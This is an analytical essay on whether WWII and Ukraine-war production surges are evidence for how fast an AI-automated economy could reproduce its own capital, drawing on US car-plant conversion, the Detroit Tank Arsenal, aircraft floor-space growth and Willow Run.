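# Wartime production surges and the self-reproduction of productive capital

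## The comparison and the quantities it mixes

A wartime production surge is a rapid rise in a country's output of arms. The United States made a few hundred tanks in 1940 and almost thirty thousand in 1943. Self-reproduction of productive capital is a different process, in which a system makes all the capital it needs for its own expansion, including the machines that make machines. Productive capital means the plants, machines and infrastructure used to make other goods, which include tank factories but not tanks. The world economy already reproduces its capital, slowly and with human workers. Several researchers have calculated how much faster it could do this if robots and computers did the work, and forecasters have looked to past wars for evidence of how quickly factories can respond.

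Growth figures for wartime production and for self-reproducing capital look similar, but they measure the growth of different things, so they don't show that war economies have matched or outpaced self-reproducing machines. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, compiled yearly growth multipliers for several arms surges. Expressed as doubling times of annual output, their figures come to about 5.6 months for American tanks in the Second World War, 8 months for American fighter aircraft and 13 months for Soviet tanks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that the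 first doubling of a self-replicating robot population would take about a year.

The data behind the second list come from input-output tables, which are official tables of what each industry buys from every other. Binder recounts that military planners who feared a war with the Soviet Union used these tables to study how fast American industry could remobilise by changing what it made. Binder uses the same kind of table to study how quickly the industrial base of an automated economy could enlarge itself.

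### What the multipliers measure

Denain and Rivière give the six cases and multipliers below. The last column gives the doubling time, calculated here from each multiplier. If annual output grows m-fold in a year, it doubles in 12 × ln 2 / ln m months.

| Case | Yearly multiplier of output before the shock | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time of annual output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5.4 months |
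| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 5.6 months |
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| World output of FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

(FPV, or first-person-view, drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link.)

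Denain and Rivière apply the wartime acceleration to robots, not these doubling times themselves. They compare the multiplier after each shock with the one before it, which gives about 2.2 for the fighters, 1.7 for American tanks and 1.4 for Soviet tanks. They then speed up the present growth of robot production by a factor in that range. For mature kinds of robot, this gives an annual output that doubles every 10 to 16 months. The approach seems sensible, and they add that the cases may be either optimistic or pessimistic for robotics.

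Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) then compares that range of 10 to 16 months with its own result, a stock of robots that doubles in roughly a year once an automated economy has settled into steady growth. Binder offers the match as a sanity check on the early ramp-up and calls the two paths broadly comparable only up to the point where the real economy substantially expands. This limit matters because an existing economy can build the robots until then, but afterward the robots and their factories have to expand the economy themselves.

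The American tank figure also averages very uneven growth. WW2 Weapons' *U.S. arms production* lists 331 tanks and self-propelled guns for 1940, 4,052 for 1941, 24,997 for 1942, 29,497 for 1943, 17,565 for 1944 and 11,968 for 1945. Output rose 89-fold from 1940 to 1943, and the cube root of that rise is 4.47, the multiplier in the table. The doubling time of 5.6 months therefore averages a twelvefold rise in 1941, a sixfold rise in 1942 and an 18 per cent rise in 1943. At the 1943 rate, annual output would have taken about four years to double. The yearly totals can't show whether the factories had reached capacity by then or the armies no longer needed more tanks. Denain and Rivière observe that wartime output fell sharply once demand disappeared.

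Much of the early speed of American tank production came from its small base in 1940. Denain and Rivière make the same point about humanoid robots, whose annual output has been doubling every six months. They argue that going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is far easier than going from half a million to a million.

The comparison also depends on which quantity doubles. Tanks made per year are a flow, the tanks in existence are a stock, and the plants that make them are another stock. According to WW2 Weapons, the United States made 29,380 tanks and self-propelled guns between the start of 1940 and the end of 1942, and slightly more than that in 1943. The cumulative total thus doubled in a single year in which annual output grew by less than a fifth, and neither figure measures the change in the stock of factories. Writers on robots also use different quantities when they give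 doubling times. Forethought means the number of robots in the world, while Denain and Rivière mean the number made each year. Treating these quantities as one matters little in a theory of steady growth, where the economy keeps its proportions and they all double together, but during a surge they grow at different rates.

### How forecasters have used the war

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, while discussing how advanced AI might translate into physical production. Industrial robot makers produce hundreds of thousands of machines a year, while carmakers produce more than 60 million cars and have over two trillion dollars in annual revenue. Shulman proposed converting car factories to make robots, citing the American conversion of civilian industry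 in the Second World War as a precedent. He estimated that the same mass of machinery would amount to a billion human-sized robots a year. At first, people would do much of the manual work, with AI systems guiding them through phones and headsets.

Shulman then asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another equal set, and he argued from costs. If the whole system were to double in a year, an owner who now spreads the cost of a factory over ten years would have to recover most of it in the first year, which would raise the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. He expected larger scale, better designs and the disappearance of wages to offset the rise, so that the robot industry would double in less than a year at first and later in months. One can doubt the offset, but his calculation uses no wartime growth figure, and Patel's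 transcript separates the conversion phase from the later doublings.

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates how many robots the conversion phase could produce. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so if converted plants were half as efficient by weight as they had been with cars, they could make some 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it possible in perhaps under five years. He notes that car companies switched to planes and tanks within years, but that once the existing industrial base is in use, further growth needs new factories, "which could take significantly longer".

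Todd's estimate contains both kinds of growth, at very different rates. Humanoid robot output was perhaps 10,000 a year when Todd wrote. To reach a billion a year in five years, it must grow tenfold every year, doubling every 3.6 months. For companies that have to build their capacity, Todd takes sustained growth of about 30 per cent a year as a lower bound, and at that rate output doubles every 2.6 years. Todd adds that Tesla more than doubled its car output in many years, but at one doubling a year, humanoid output would still take 17 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion. Todd expects advanced AI to make the scale-up two to ten times faster than history would suggest, but that figure is a guess that doesn't come from the historical record.

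Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied to Todd with figures for aircraft. After a quick look at the data, Kokotajlo thought that wartime output of combat aircraft had grown about tenfold in the first one to two years, then slowed to roughly doubling each year. Based on this, Kokotajlo made a self-described wild guess that a human economy as committed to robots as the Allies were to aircraft might increase robot production from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years. With superintelligent AI in charge, Kokotajlo guessed it would take about one year. Todd answered that tenfold growth for five years running was a lot, and that wartime production had not quite grown that fast.

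Todd's answer seems right, and the aircraft pattern shows why. If robot output rises tenfold once, from 10,000 to 100,000 a year, and then only doubles annually, it needs another 13 years to reach a billion. The five-year guess extends the initial burst and leaves out the slowdown that followed it. Someone could still defend five years on the ground that the world's car industry has far more convertible plant than robot makers would need to reach a million or even a hundred million robots a year. That may be true, but this argument depends on the size of the car industry, and the growth rate of aircraft production doesn't support it.

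*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and co-authors published in 2025, makes more limited use of the comparison. An appendix likens the first robot build-out to the conversion of civilian economies in the Second World War and supposes that superintelligent management would make the build-out about five times faster. For the robot economy's later growth, it uses other yardsticks, including the time a car factory needs to produce its own weight in cars and the time plants and insects need to multiply. Denain and Rivière say that they mostly set aside robots that build robots, and they assume human engineers and workers throughout. Kokotajlo's extrapolation comes closest to treating a surge as open-ended growth. The others mostly distinguish the two, although this isn't clear from the headline doubling times alone.

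### Conversion, outside supply and self-reproduction

An industry's output can grow through conversion, the switching of existing plants, machines, workers or materials from one product to another with no increase in their total. The car plants in Todd's estimate are an example. Conversion can be very fast because the expensive things already exist. It can also fall short of expectations, since a plant depends on layers of suppliers that have to switch as well. One reader commenting on Todd's estimate objected that factories are seldom the bottleneck, that the flow of parts and materials usually is, and that a robot with many precise joints is much harder to make than a car.

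An industry can also expand through externally supplied growth, in which a much larger economy around it makes the machines and materials for its new plant. According to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, a study from the National Defense University, American aircraft production had 13 million square feet of floor space before the war and more than 167 million in 1943. The chapter also counts about 40 additional engine and propeller plants. Floor space is a crude measure of capital, but longer shifts can hardly explain a thirteenfold rise. Synthetic rubber, the fastest case in the table above, also began from almost nothing. So conversion can't simply be assumed to explain the wartime record. But other industries made the steel and machine tools that went into new aircraft factories, and the aircraft industry could grow very fast because it was small beside its suppliers.

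Self-reproduction also requires the system to supply its own expansion. Closure is the usual word for the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a system can produce without outside supply. Robot factories that buy their bearings, chips and electricity from the ordinary economy may double quickly, but part of that speed comes from the economy they buy from. *AI 2027* describes a robot economy that would double in about a year if it were truly autonomous, and faster through trade with the human economy. A note explains that trade gives the greatest boost early on, while the robot economy is small and has plenty to buy or cannibalise.

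These terms mean little until one has drawn a boundary around the system being measured. A new aircraft plant in 1942 came from outside the aircraft industry, but it was still domestic capital that American industry had made, in part with machine tools and steel that would otherwise have gone to civilian uses. Aircraft capital might therefore multiply many times over while the nation's capital rose modestly or barely at all, and only the growth of the nation's capital bears on how fast an industrial system can reproduce.

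### The identity

For an economy with a fixed boundary, one line of arithmetic keeps the sources of a surge apart:

Q = K × s × u × a

Q is the arms output of a year. K is the economy's whole stock of productive capital, s is the share of it used to make arms, u is the utilisation of that share (how intensively it runs, for example in hours a week), and a is the arms output per unit of capital in use. The equation is true by definition, so it can't explain on its own why Q grew, but anyone who uses it to account for a growth rate has to say which term changed. It covers only production. An army can also receive more equipment by drawing down stocks, for instance when a depot repairs old tanks, without any rise in Q.

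The share s cannot exceed one, and its practical ceiling is lower because some capital must keep producing food and electricity. The possible size of a surge depends on where s starts. An economy that begins with 2 per cent of its capital in arms production can increase arms output at most fiftyfold by raising s, while one that begins with 20 per cent can increase it at most fivefold. A peaceful country can therefore show a larger surge than one already armed, even if its factories are no better.

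Utilisation is limited by the 168 hours in a week. A plant that ran 40 hours a week can gain a factor of at most 4.2, and one that ran 80 hours a factor of at most 2.1. In practice the gain is smaller, because machines stop for maintenance. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes an emergency level of utilisation, "as in wartime mobilization", in which staff work around the clock but machines stop for repairs, tool changes and cooling. It treats the full 168 hours as a theoretical maximum.

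Output per unit of capital, a, has no such fixed limit. It rises when workers gain experience, when engineers simplify a design or when a manager puts more people on each machine, and it can fall when a plant takes on an unfamiliar product. But it keeps rising only if people keep finding improvements. Capital, K, can keep growing without any change in technique because new plant can help make more plant, whereas each car plant switched to war production leaves one fewer to switch. K has no arithmetical limit, though shortages of ore, energy or land may eventually stop its growth.

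Over any period, the logarithmic growth rates of the four terms add up to that of Q. Suppose that in three years an economy raises s from 2 to 40 per cent, doubles the hours its plants run, gets 50 per cent more arms from each machine-hour and adds 10 per cent to its productive capital. Arms output rises by 20 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.1, or 66-fold, so annual output doubles about every six months. These numbers are invented, chosen to give a result close to the American tank record. The growth of capital accounts for little more than 2 per cent of the logarithmic rise, and at its own growth rate the capital stock would double in about 22 years.

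### A hundred plants

In a hypothetical economy with 100 identical plants, 10 make tanks and the government switches 20 more to tanks each year. Tank output doubles in six months. The next doubling takes a year and the one after it two years, because 20 plants are a smaller share of the growing total. After four and a half years, all 100 plants make tanks and output levels off at ten times its initial level, without any new plants having been built. An observer who extrapolated from the first year, when output tripled, would forecast the output of 810 tank plants after four years.

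If the same economy keeps a tenth of its plants on tanks and expands the whole stock by 25 per cent a year, tank output takes 3.1 years to double and 10.3 years to reach ten times its first level. The economy therefore appears slower for a decade, but by then it has 1,000 plants, of which 100 make tanks and 900 make other things. Growth continues at the same rate for as long as materials last.

Self-reproduction can overtake conversion within the early years. If the stock of plants doubled annually, as in the estimates for automated economies, tank output would overtake that of the converting economy after about 2.7 years and reach ten times its starting level after 3.3. Which process produces more, and for how long, depends on how much plant there is to convert, how fast it can switch and how fast new plant can reproduce.

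Suppose instead that outside suppliers build 20 new tank plants a year and nobody converts existing plants. For the first four and a half years, tank output follows exactly the same path as under conversion, so one cannot tell the two cases apart from output figures alone. One also has to count the plants, floor space and machine tools, and find out who made them.

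## American car plants turned to war production

The American car industry is the best-known case of wartime conversion, and its records show roughly which plants were converted and which were new. In 1940 the industry employed about 516,000 people and sold 3.7 million cars. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American defence think tank, reports an estimate that 95 per cent of the industry was on defence work by July 1942. San Jose State University puts the industry's wartime output at 2.6 million military trucks and more than 600,000 jeeps. These came mostly from converted plants, while tanks, whose growth figures forecasters have borrowed, came largely from new ones.

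### From the first orders to the last cars

The first large defence orders came in 1940, but for a year and a half the government did not require carmakers to stop building cars. The companies had little reason to stop voluntarily, because sales were recovering after the Depression and war contracts required tools and buildings with little use in peacetime. In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who ran the government's production office, persuaded the companies to cut car output by about a fifth from August. Before the cut began, Time's *Autos* column estimated that it would release 70,000 skilled workers and 1.38 million tons of steel, nearly 2 per cent of national capacity.

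The government later made the reduction compulsory and raised it to 43 per cent. Even so, *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (Clark, 1942), an article in *Harper's Magazine*, reports that the industry sold more than 4.3 million cars and commercial trucks as 1941 models. With the old plants still busy, the car companies planned in October 1941 to do 62 per cent of their defence work in new plants that the government paid for, and 38 per cent in converted ones. The split reflects policy as well as engineering, because a line that was building cars wasn't available for guns, even if its machines were suited to making them.

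Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 ended the delay. The War Production Board, a new agency with power over materials and civilian output, decided at its first meeting in January 1942 to let companies finish their January quotas and then stop building passenger cars. Companies built the last ones in February. Car sales fell below 223,000 in 1942 and to 139 in 1943. The industry's defence work grew by 46 per cent within two months of the halt, and by July it used nearly all the companies' resources.

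### What converting a plant involved

The War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942), a transcript of a conference held that February, describes how officials approached an industry. They first estimated the smallest amount of its normal product that civilians and the armed forces still needed, and checked how long existing stocks would last. They then worked out how much plant this left free. For that plant, they looked for a war product that suited the machines and needed the fewest new tools. Sometimes it made sense to let one or two companies supply the whole civilian minimum and convert the others completely. Car output, unlike food output, could fall to almost nothing because Americans already owned millions of cars and could keep driving them until they wore out.

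Inside the plant, workers cleared the assembly line and sorted the machines. General-purpose machine tools, such as lathes, drills and grinders, can cut many different parts with different settings and attachments. A caption in the Detroit Public Library's *Workers operating radial drill at Fisher Body Division plant* (1942) describes how workers finished a diesel crankcase, fitted a new cutting tool and a new fixture (the frame that holds a part in position), and started drilling a gun housing 19 minutes later. Both jobs were war work, and somebody had already designed and made the second fixture, so the 19 minutes cover only the last step of a conversion.

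Other equipment could make only one thing. A machine built to bore every cylinder of a particular engine block was useless for a different engine. Dies, the shaped steel blocks that press sheet metal into car bodies, were likewise made for a particular body. Companies had to rebuild, store or scrap such equipment. They wanted to keep the dies, which had a book value of $60 million, so that they could return to car production quickly. Time reported alarm in Detroit at rumours that the War Production Board would have all the dies melted down for munitions.

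Toolmakers then had to supply new dies, fixtures and jigs, which guide a cutting tool. This was often the hard part, because weapons needed more work than cars. Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, compared the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The Allison's connecting rod took 93 machining operations against 25 for the Cadillac's, its crankshaft took 80 against 62, and its cylinder block had 17 pieces where the Cadillac's had one. If each operation took about the same time, machines switched from Cadillac to Allison rods would make roughly a quarter as many. Conversion can therefore raise the share of capital in arms production while lowering the output of each machine.

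New machine tools were scarce, so officials also looked for complete sets among existing ones. Philip Reed, who ran the board's industry branches, explained that a company might not have all the machines needed for any one war product, and that two or more companies might have to combine theirs. Reed also worried that trained workers might leave between a plant's last civilian product and its first weapon. His answer was to let a company with a firm conversion schedule keep making some civilian goods, mainly from stocks on hand, until the war work was ready.

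Retraining took time away from production elsewhere. New contractors sent staff to learn at firms that already made the same weapon, and some of those firms asked whether they were supposed to train others or produce. The industry's workforce stayed about the same size. Time magazine put Detroit's wartime arms payroll at 505,000, compared with a peak of 498,000 in 1941, although the two totals don't show how many were the same people.

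The big carmakers' suppliers also had to change products. By July 1943 more than 22,000 companies in 43 states were working on the car industry's defence contracts, many of them small firms making components. After Pearl Harbor the carmakers had formed a council through which they shared patents and production methods they would normally have kept from competitors.

### How much machinery could the plants reuse?

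Walter Reuther, who directed the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, proposed using the car plants for aircraft a year before Pearl Harbor. In his radio address *More Airplanes for Defense*, Reuther (1940) promised 500 fighter planes a day after six months of preparation, while new factories would need 18 months to two years. The plan relied on idle capacity. Reuther said that the industry ran at half its maximum over a year, that body presses in Cleveland stood idle half the time, and that a Chevrolet forging plant in Detroit ran at 60 per cent even in the busy season. Toolmakers would adapt these machines with new dies, jigs and fixtures, and postponing the 1942 car models would free 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics for the work.

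Reuther was thus proposing mainly to raise utilisation, and car production would have continued. He also proposed that the companies pool their equipment and workers, and that a board of government, management and labour run the programme. These two proposals alarmed the companies more, and Clark thought they did more to kill the plan than any doubt about the machines.

The Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941), however, reported doubts from unnamed American production experts, who cited too few machine tools, too little aluminium and the other defence jobs that car plants already had. The union also kept a list of objections with the text of Reuther's address. One was that the industry's forging hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, while aircraft engine parts needed 40,000. Another was that machining took only a small part of the hours needed to build a plane. The second seems more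 serious, because spare lathes are little help if most of the work is assembly.

C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, answered Reuther in a public debate in March 1942, recorded in *Conversion Policy Is at Issue* (1942). Wilson said that very few of the company's large presses could make aircraft parts, and that Reuther's plan called for more planes of a single type than President Roosevelt's 1943 target of 120,000 for all types. Clark, who was sympathetic to Reuther, also called the plan's figure of 500 planes a day ridiculous and thought it was meant to get attention.

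In December 1940 the industry said that 10 or 15 per cent of its facilities could do defence work, while Reuther said that 85 per cent of its machinery was convertible. In October 1941, with cuts in car production on the way, the engineer Alex Taub told a congressional committee that people now freely admitted that 50 per cent was convertible, and perhaps 70 per cent in some areas. The machines hadn't changed in those ten months. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later testified that the companies had supplied inaccurate data, and a Senate committee noted that they changed their position only when they could no longer build cars. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the companies deliberately misled anyone.

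Clark objected to all these percentages because nobody had said what the machines were to be converted to make. If the army had wanted millions of trucks, practically all of the machines would have been usable, but machine guns or cartridge cases would have been much harder to produce with them. This seems right, and it means that a single figure for convertibility tells us little without a list of orders.

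None of the percentages is a count of machines that the companies actually reused, and the best evidence on the outcome is indirect. An industry that was 95 per cent on war work by mid-1942 clearly had more than 15 per cent of its facilities available, but a company can fill an old building with new machines. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. Later in the war, Time's *Autos* column reported Wilson's estimate that General Motors would soon have only 17 per cent of the machine tools it needed to make cars at half the prewar rate. Some of the missing tools may have been in use for war work, and others stored, altered or worn out. Wilson also had a reason to lower hopes of a quick return to car production. The industry's first estimate was almost certainly too low, but these figures don't show whether the reused share was nearer a third or two-thirds.

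### Tanks from new factories

In 1940 the American army had 28 tanks ready for combat. It ordered new ones from two locomotive builders and from Chrysler, whose engineers had never seen a tank. Knudsen wanted Chrysler to have a new plant, because tanks needed a different factory layout and he was still reluctant to cut car production. Bos and Talbot (2001), in *Enough and On Time*, a history of the resulting Detroit Arsenal, write that Chrysler had idle capacity but preferred to save the space for future cars. If the government owned the tank plant, Chrysler also wouldn't be left with a useless factory after the war. The government agreed to build and equip the plant for $21 million.

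| Date | Event at the Detroit Arsenal | Months after the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 1940 | Army and Chrysler sign the contract | 0 |
| 11 September 1940 | Ground preparation begins | 1 |
| Late January 1941 | Workers start moving in heavy machinery | 5 |
| 11 April 1941 | First tank drives a short distance | 8 |
| Early December 1941 | Plant ships its 500th tank | 16 |
| April 1942 | Plant delivers its 2,000th tank | 20 |
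| December 1942 | Plant delivers 907 tanks, its monthly record | 28 |

The first tank appeared eight months after the contract, not much later than the six months Reuther had promised for converted plants. Construction was evidently not the main delay, since workers installed machines before the last wall was in place. High-volume production took longer to reach. The plant averaged about 65 tanks a month between April and December 1941, and well over 300 a month over the next four or five months. Employment rose from 230 hourly workers in April 1941 to almost 5,400 in late 1942, when the plant was running around the clock, seven days a week. K. T. Keller, Chrysler's president, recalled that the plant never had all the machine tools and equipment its schedules required.

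The Detroit Arsenal and a second new plant, run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, made 35,371 tanks during the war. That was 40 per cent of the American total of 88,410, and about three-quarters of the roughly 47,000 made in plants run by car companies. Judging by where tanks were assembled, then, conversion doesn't account for most of the car industry's tank output.

This measure overstates how much was new. The Detroit Arsenal became a final assembly plant for parts from more than 700 suppliers, and converted car plants made components for tanks as well as aircraft. Chrysler also brought managers and engineers who were used to changing car models every year. In July 1942 the plant switched from the M3 tank to the M4 Sherman without stopping production. The assembly hall was new, as were the 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 jigs and fixtures that the plant needed to start work, but the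 organisation that ran the plant and much of the supply network already existed.

Other products used different mixes of old and new plant. Aircraft engines needed so many new tools that Ford built a new factory for them beside its River Rouge car works. The government's Defense Plant Corporation spent $767 million on plants for carmakers, half of everything it financed through the War Department. Denain and Rivière's growth multiplier for American tanks thus reflects both the speed of converting a supply network and the speed of building new assembly plants.

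### What made conversion work

Wanek gives much of the credit to government power over civilian production. The timing supports this for the car industry. After 18 months of negotiation and partial cuts, the industry was ordered to stop making cars, and it then switched in about six months. Wanek thinks central authority mattered less for tanks because they came from new plants. But late control over materials still delayed tank production. In November 1942, a shortage of steel tracks kept more than 10,000 tanks from being finished on time.

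Public money also mattered, because neither carmakers nor toolmakers would pay for capacity that might be worthless in peacetime. For products with uncertain costs, the army often repaid a manufacturer's approved expenses and added a fixed fee. Wanek acknowledges complaints that this arrangement encouraged waste, but argues that it let companies retool quickly for the constant design changes.

From 1938 the army could place small educational orders, which paid manufacturers to learn how to make a weapon before a war. Winchester estimated that one such order brought full production of the M1 rifle forward by a year. Only two of the orders were for tanks, and neither helped much. Wanek draws on this history to recommend a standing reserve of civilian manufacturers, which might cost less than building defence plants from scratch. He also concedes that the wartime effort depended on costly new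 construction, so the history is better evidence for preparing in advance than for expecting conversion to be cheap.

### Where growth levelled off

American tank output grew only slowly in 1943 because the army had cut its requirements. By then the 16 tank plants of the car and locomotive companies could together make 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000, and four of the plants closed by the end of the year. The Detroit Arsenal delivered 6,612 tanks in 1943, more than in any other year, but its monthly average of 551 was far below the 907 of December 1942.

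The share of the car industry's plant on war work could hardly rise after July 1942, but American arms production kept growing and peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, as Alan Gropman notes in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. Part of the lag arose because a plant can be fully committed to war work months before its new line runs at volume. New factories, longer hours and growing experience also raised output, and the car industry's figures don't separate their effects. Demand limited tank production, though a shortage of plant that could be converted may have held back some other weapons.

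## American aircraft and merchant ships

The American aircraft industry had much less plant to convert than the car industry. In the late 1930s its output was worth about 3.5 per cent as much as the country's cars, and a quarter as much as its cans. According to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* (Craven and Cate, 1955), workers assembled planes in one place, largely by hand, until 1940, and no two planes of the same model were quite alike. The country therefore had to build most of the industry that supplied its wartime air forces, which makes aircraft a good test of the claim that wartime growth was mostly conversion.

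### Output from 1939 to 1944

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year, about 25 times the output of 1939. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, notes that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought the country lacked the capacity to build that many. In June the army's chief of staff estimated that the army alone might need planes at a rate of 36,000 a year by April 1942, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The official counts of military aircraft, in round numbers, are as follows.

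| Year | Military aircraft built | Multiple of the year before | Doubling time of annual output at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | | |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 2.9 | 8 months |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 3.2 | 7 months |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 1.8 | 14 months |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 1.1 | 6 years |

From 1939 to 1944, the number of aircraft built each year rose about 46-fold, equivalent to doubling every 11 months. Officials also measured output by weight, because a heavy bomber takes far more work to build than a trainer. By weight, annual output rose 64-fold, equivalent to doubling every 10 months. The yearly figures roughly match the pattern that Kokotajlo described to Todd. Output grew ninefold in the first two years, and after 1941 each year's multiple was smaller than the last.

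Part of the slowdown in 1944 came from lower demand. In a report that Ilzetzki quotes, the War Production Board wrote that every quarterly aircraft schedule that year was lower than the one before, partly because the air forces were losing fewer planes than expected. By then the army and navy were scrapping usable planes to make room for new ones.

### Foreign orders and public money

The first large orders came from abroad. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 bombers from Lockheed in a contract worth perhaps $25 million, when the company's yearly revenue was $2 million to $3 million. By 1940 Britain and France had together ordered more than 6,000 American planes for about $573 million, roughly seven times the value of the industry's entire 1936 output. They also invested $72 million in American aircraft factories. French money doubled the floor space of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and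 helped its rival Wright triple its own. By one estimate, this foreign investment brought the expansion forward by a year. At the growth rates of 1940 and 1941, a year's head start meant about three times as much output at any given date.

American funding came more slowly. Aircraft companies were as wary as carmakers of paying for wartime plants, and banks were reluctant to lend. While Congress debated the tax and profit rules for defence work, buying almost stopped, and a hundred days after Roosevelt's speech the government had ordered only 343 planes. Congress then let companies write off a new plant over 5 years instead of 20, but the expansion was still far more than they could finance. The Defense Plant Corporation, which also paid for new plants run by carmakers, financed much of it. By the end of the war the federal government owned about 90 per cent of American aircraft manufacturing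 capacity, and private companies ran the plants under contract. Craven and Cate credit much of the programme's success to the capacity these decisions created in 1940 and 1941.

The aircraft industry's floor space grew thirteenfold by 1943, which is 3.7 doublings, or one about every 13 months if the count starts in 1939. Floor space for aircraft engines alone went from 1.7 million square feet to 75 million by the end of the war. The airframe plants, which built everything but the engines, propellers and equipment, employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943. A narrower count that covers only the main contractors gives an eight- or ninefold rise in floor space and a tenfold rise in labour, which still means that most of the plant in use at the peak was new.

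So conversion can't explain the growth in airframes. On the figures above, the whole prewar industry would have filled about 8 per cent of the floor space of 1943. Conversion explains more of the supply of parts. Subcontractors and licensees made about 10 per cent of aircraft by weight in 1940 and roughly half over the whole war, and many were established manufacturers in other trades. Refrigerator makers built propellers, and the car industry built about 56 per cent of the engines. Even so, Ford's existing tools met only a tenth of its needs for making the Pratt & Whitney engine.

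### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, west of Detroit, was the most famous of the new factories, and it took far longer to become productive than to build. Ford meant to mass-produce the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had designed in San Diego. When the Ford executive Charles Sorensen visited Consolidated, the work there reminded him of a tailor fitting a suit. Builders broke ground in April 1941, and Ford finished its first complete bomber 17 months later, in September 1942. By comparison, Chrysler had driven the first tank from its Detroit Arsenal 8 months after signing the contract.

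Early on, Ford's engineers found that drawings existed for only about 80 per cent of the B-24 and that many contradicted each other. Consolidated's foremen had kept much of the missing information in their heads. Ford redrew the entire plane, replacing 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that people new to aircraft work could follow.

The plane was also poorly suited to car production methods. A car of the time had about 5,000 parts, while the B-25, a smaller bomber than the B-24, had some 165,000, not counting those in its engines and instruments. Carmakers normally settled a design before they laid out a factory for it, but the air forces kept changing their planes in response to combat. Each change could require new tools, new parts and a different route through the plant. As a compromise, the industry built standard planes and then flew them to modification centres, where crews added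 the latest changes. This protected the production lines from disruption, but the centres used between a quarter and a half of all the labour that went into military aircraft.

Willow Run produced almost nothing for its first two years, and officials considered taking it over. Output then rose quickly, and in August 1944, its best month, the plant completed more than 400 bombers with very little labour per plane, some 40 months after the groundbreaking. The Aerospace Industries Association's *50,000 planes a year* credits it with a record airframe weight. By then, however, the army wanted the larger B-29 more than the B-24. Three of the five B-24 assembly lines had closed by 1945, leaving only Willow Run and San Diego. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) attributes the closures to Ford's proficiency, but the fall in demand probably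 contributed as much.

Willow Run was an extreme case of a common delay. Contractors put up some aircraft factories in as little as 30 days, but nearly every wartime model took more than a year to get from its 5th plane to its 500th. Most had already taken two to three years to get from the start of design to the fifth plane, so almost all the planes that the United States built in large numbers were designs begun before June 1940. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a chapter of the air forces' statistical digest, their planners had to forecast needs far ahead because some items took up to two years to produce. Floor space is therefore an early measure of capacity and somewhat overstates it, since it would have included Willow Run's huge halls well before they produced many bombers.

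### Why this was not self-reproduction

The aircraft industry's floor space doubled about as fast as Binder and Forethought expect the machines in an automated economy to double. But the industry made almost none of its own capital. It got its lathes and presses from machine-tool builders, its aluminium from smelters and its buildings from construction firms. If the government had cut it off from these suppliers in 1941, it could not have expanded by reinvesting its output, because its output was planes. Its rate of self-reproduction was therefore close to zero while its plant grew thirteenfold.

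This growth was supplied from outside the industry, and it could be so fast because the industry began so small. There were 59,000 airframe workers in 1940, compared with 516,000 people in the car industry. Suppose, for illustration, that aircraft makers held half of one per cent of the nation's productive capital before the war. A thirteenfold expansion would then take new capital equal to 6 per cent of the national stock, which a large economy can supply in a few years if it postpones other projects. If the industry had begun with 10 per cent of the national stock, the same expansion would have needed more capital than the whole country had.

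The burden on suppliers also grows with each doubling. The first doubling of aircraft floor space took 13 million square feet of new building. Another doubling after 1943 would have taken 167 million, more than all the floor space built for the industry since the war began. Spending would also have hit a limit. Ilzetzki puts the peak of aircraft purchases at 10 per cent of prewar GDP. If purchases had kept doubling every year from that peak, they would have exceeded prewar GDP in a little over three years.

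Delays also matter less when the supplies come from outside. The government could start dozens of factories at once with machines from existing suppliers, so a two-year wait for full output postponed the surge without making it smaller. In a self-reproducing system, the finished plants have to make the equipment for the next ones, so the wait slows every round of growth. A slow start like Willow Run's would therefore have held back a self-reproducing industry much more than it held back the United States. Suppose each working plant makes the equipment for one more plant a year. If new plants start work at once, the number of plants doubles every 8 months. If each takes a year to start, the doubling time rises to 15 months, and with a two-year delay it rises to about 20 months. (The yearly growth rate g solves g = e^(−gT), where T is the delay in years.)

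The fate of the aircraft plants after the war suggests how specialised they were. The government sold many of them for a fraction of their cost. Some became airports, and Willow Run went to a new car company. Much of the tooling fitted only one model of aircraft, and its owners scrapped it.

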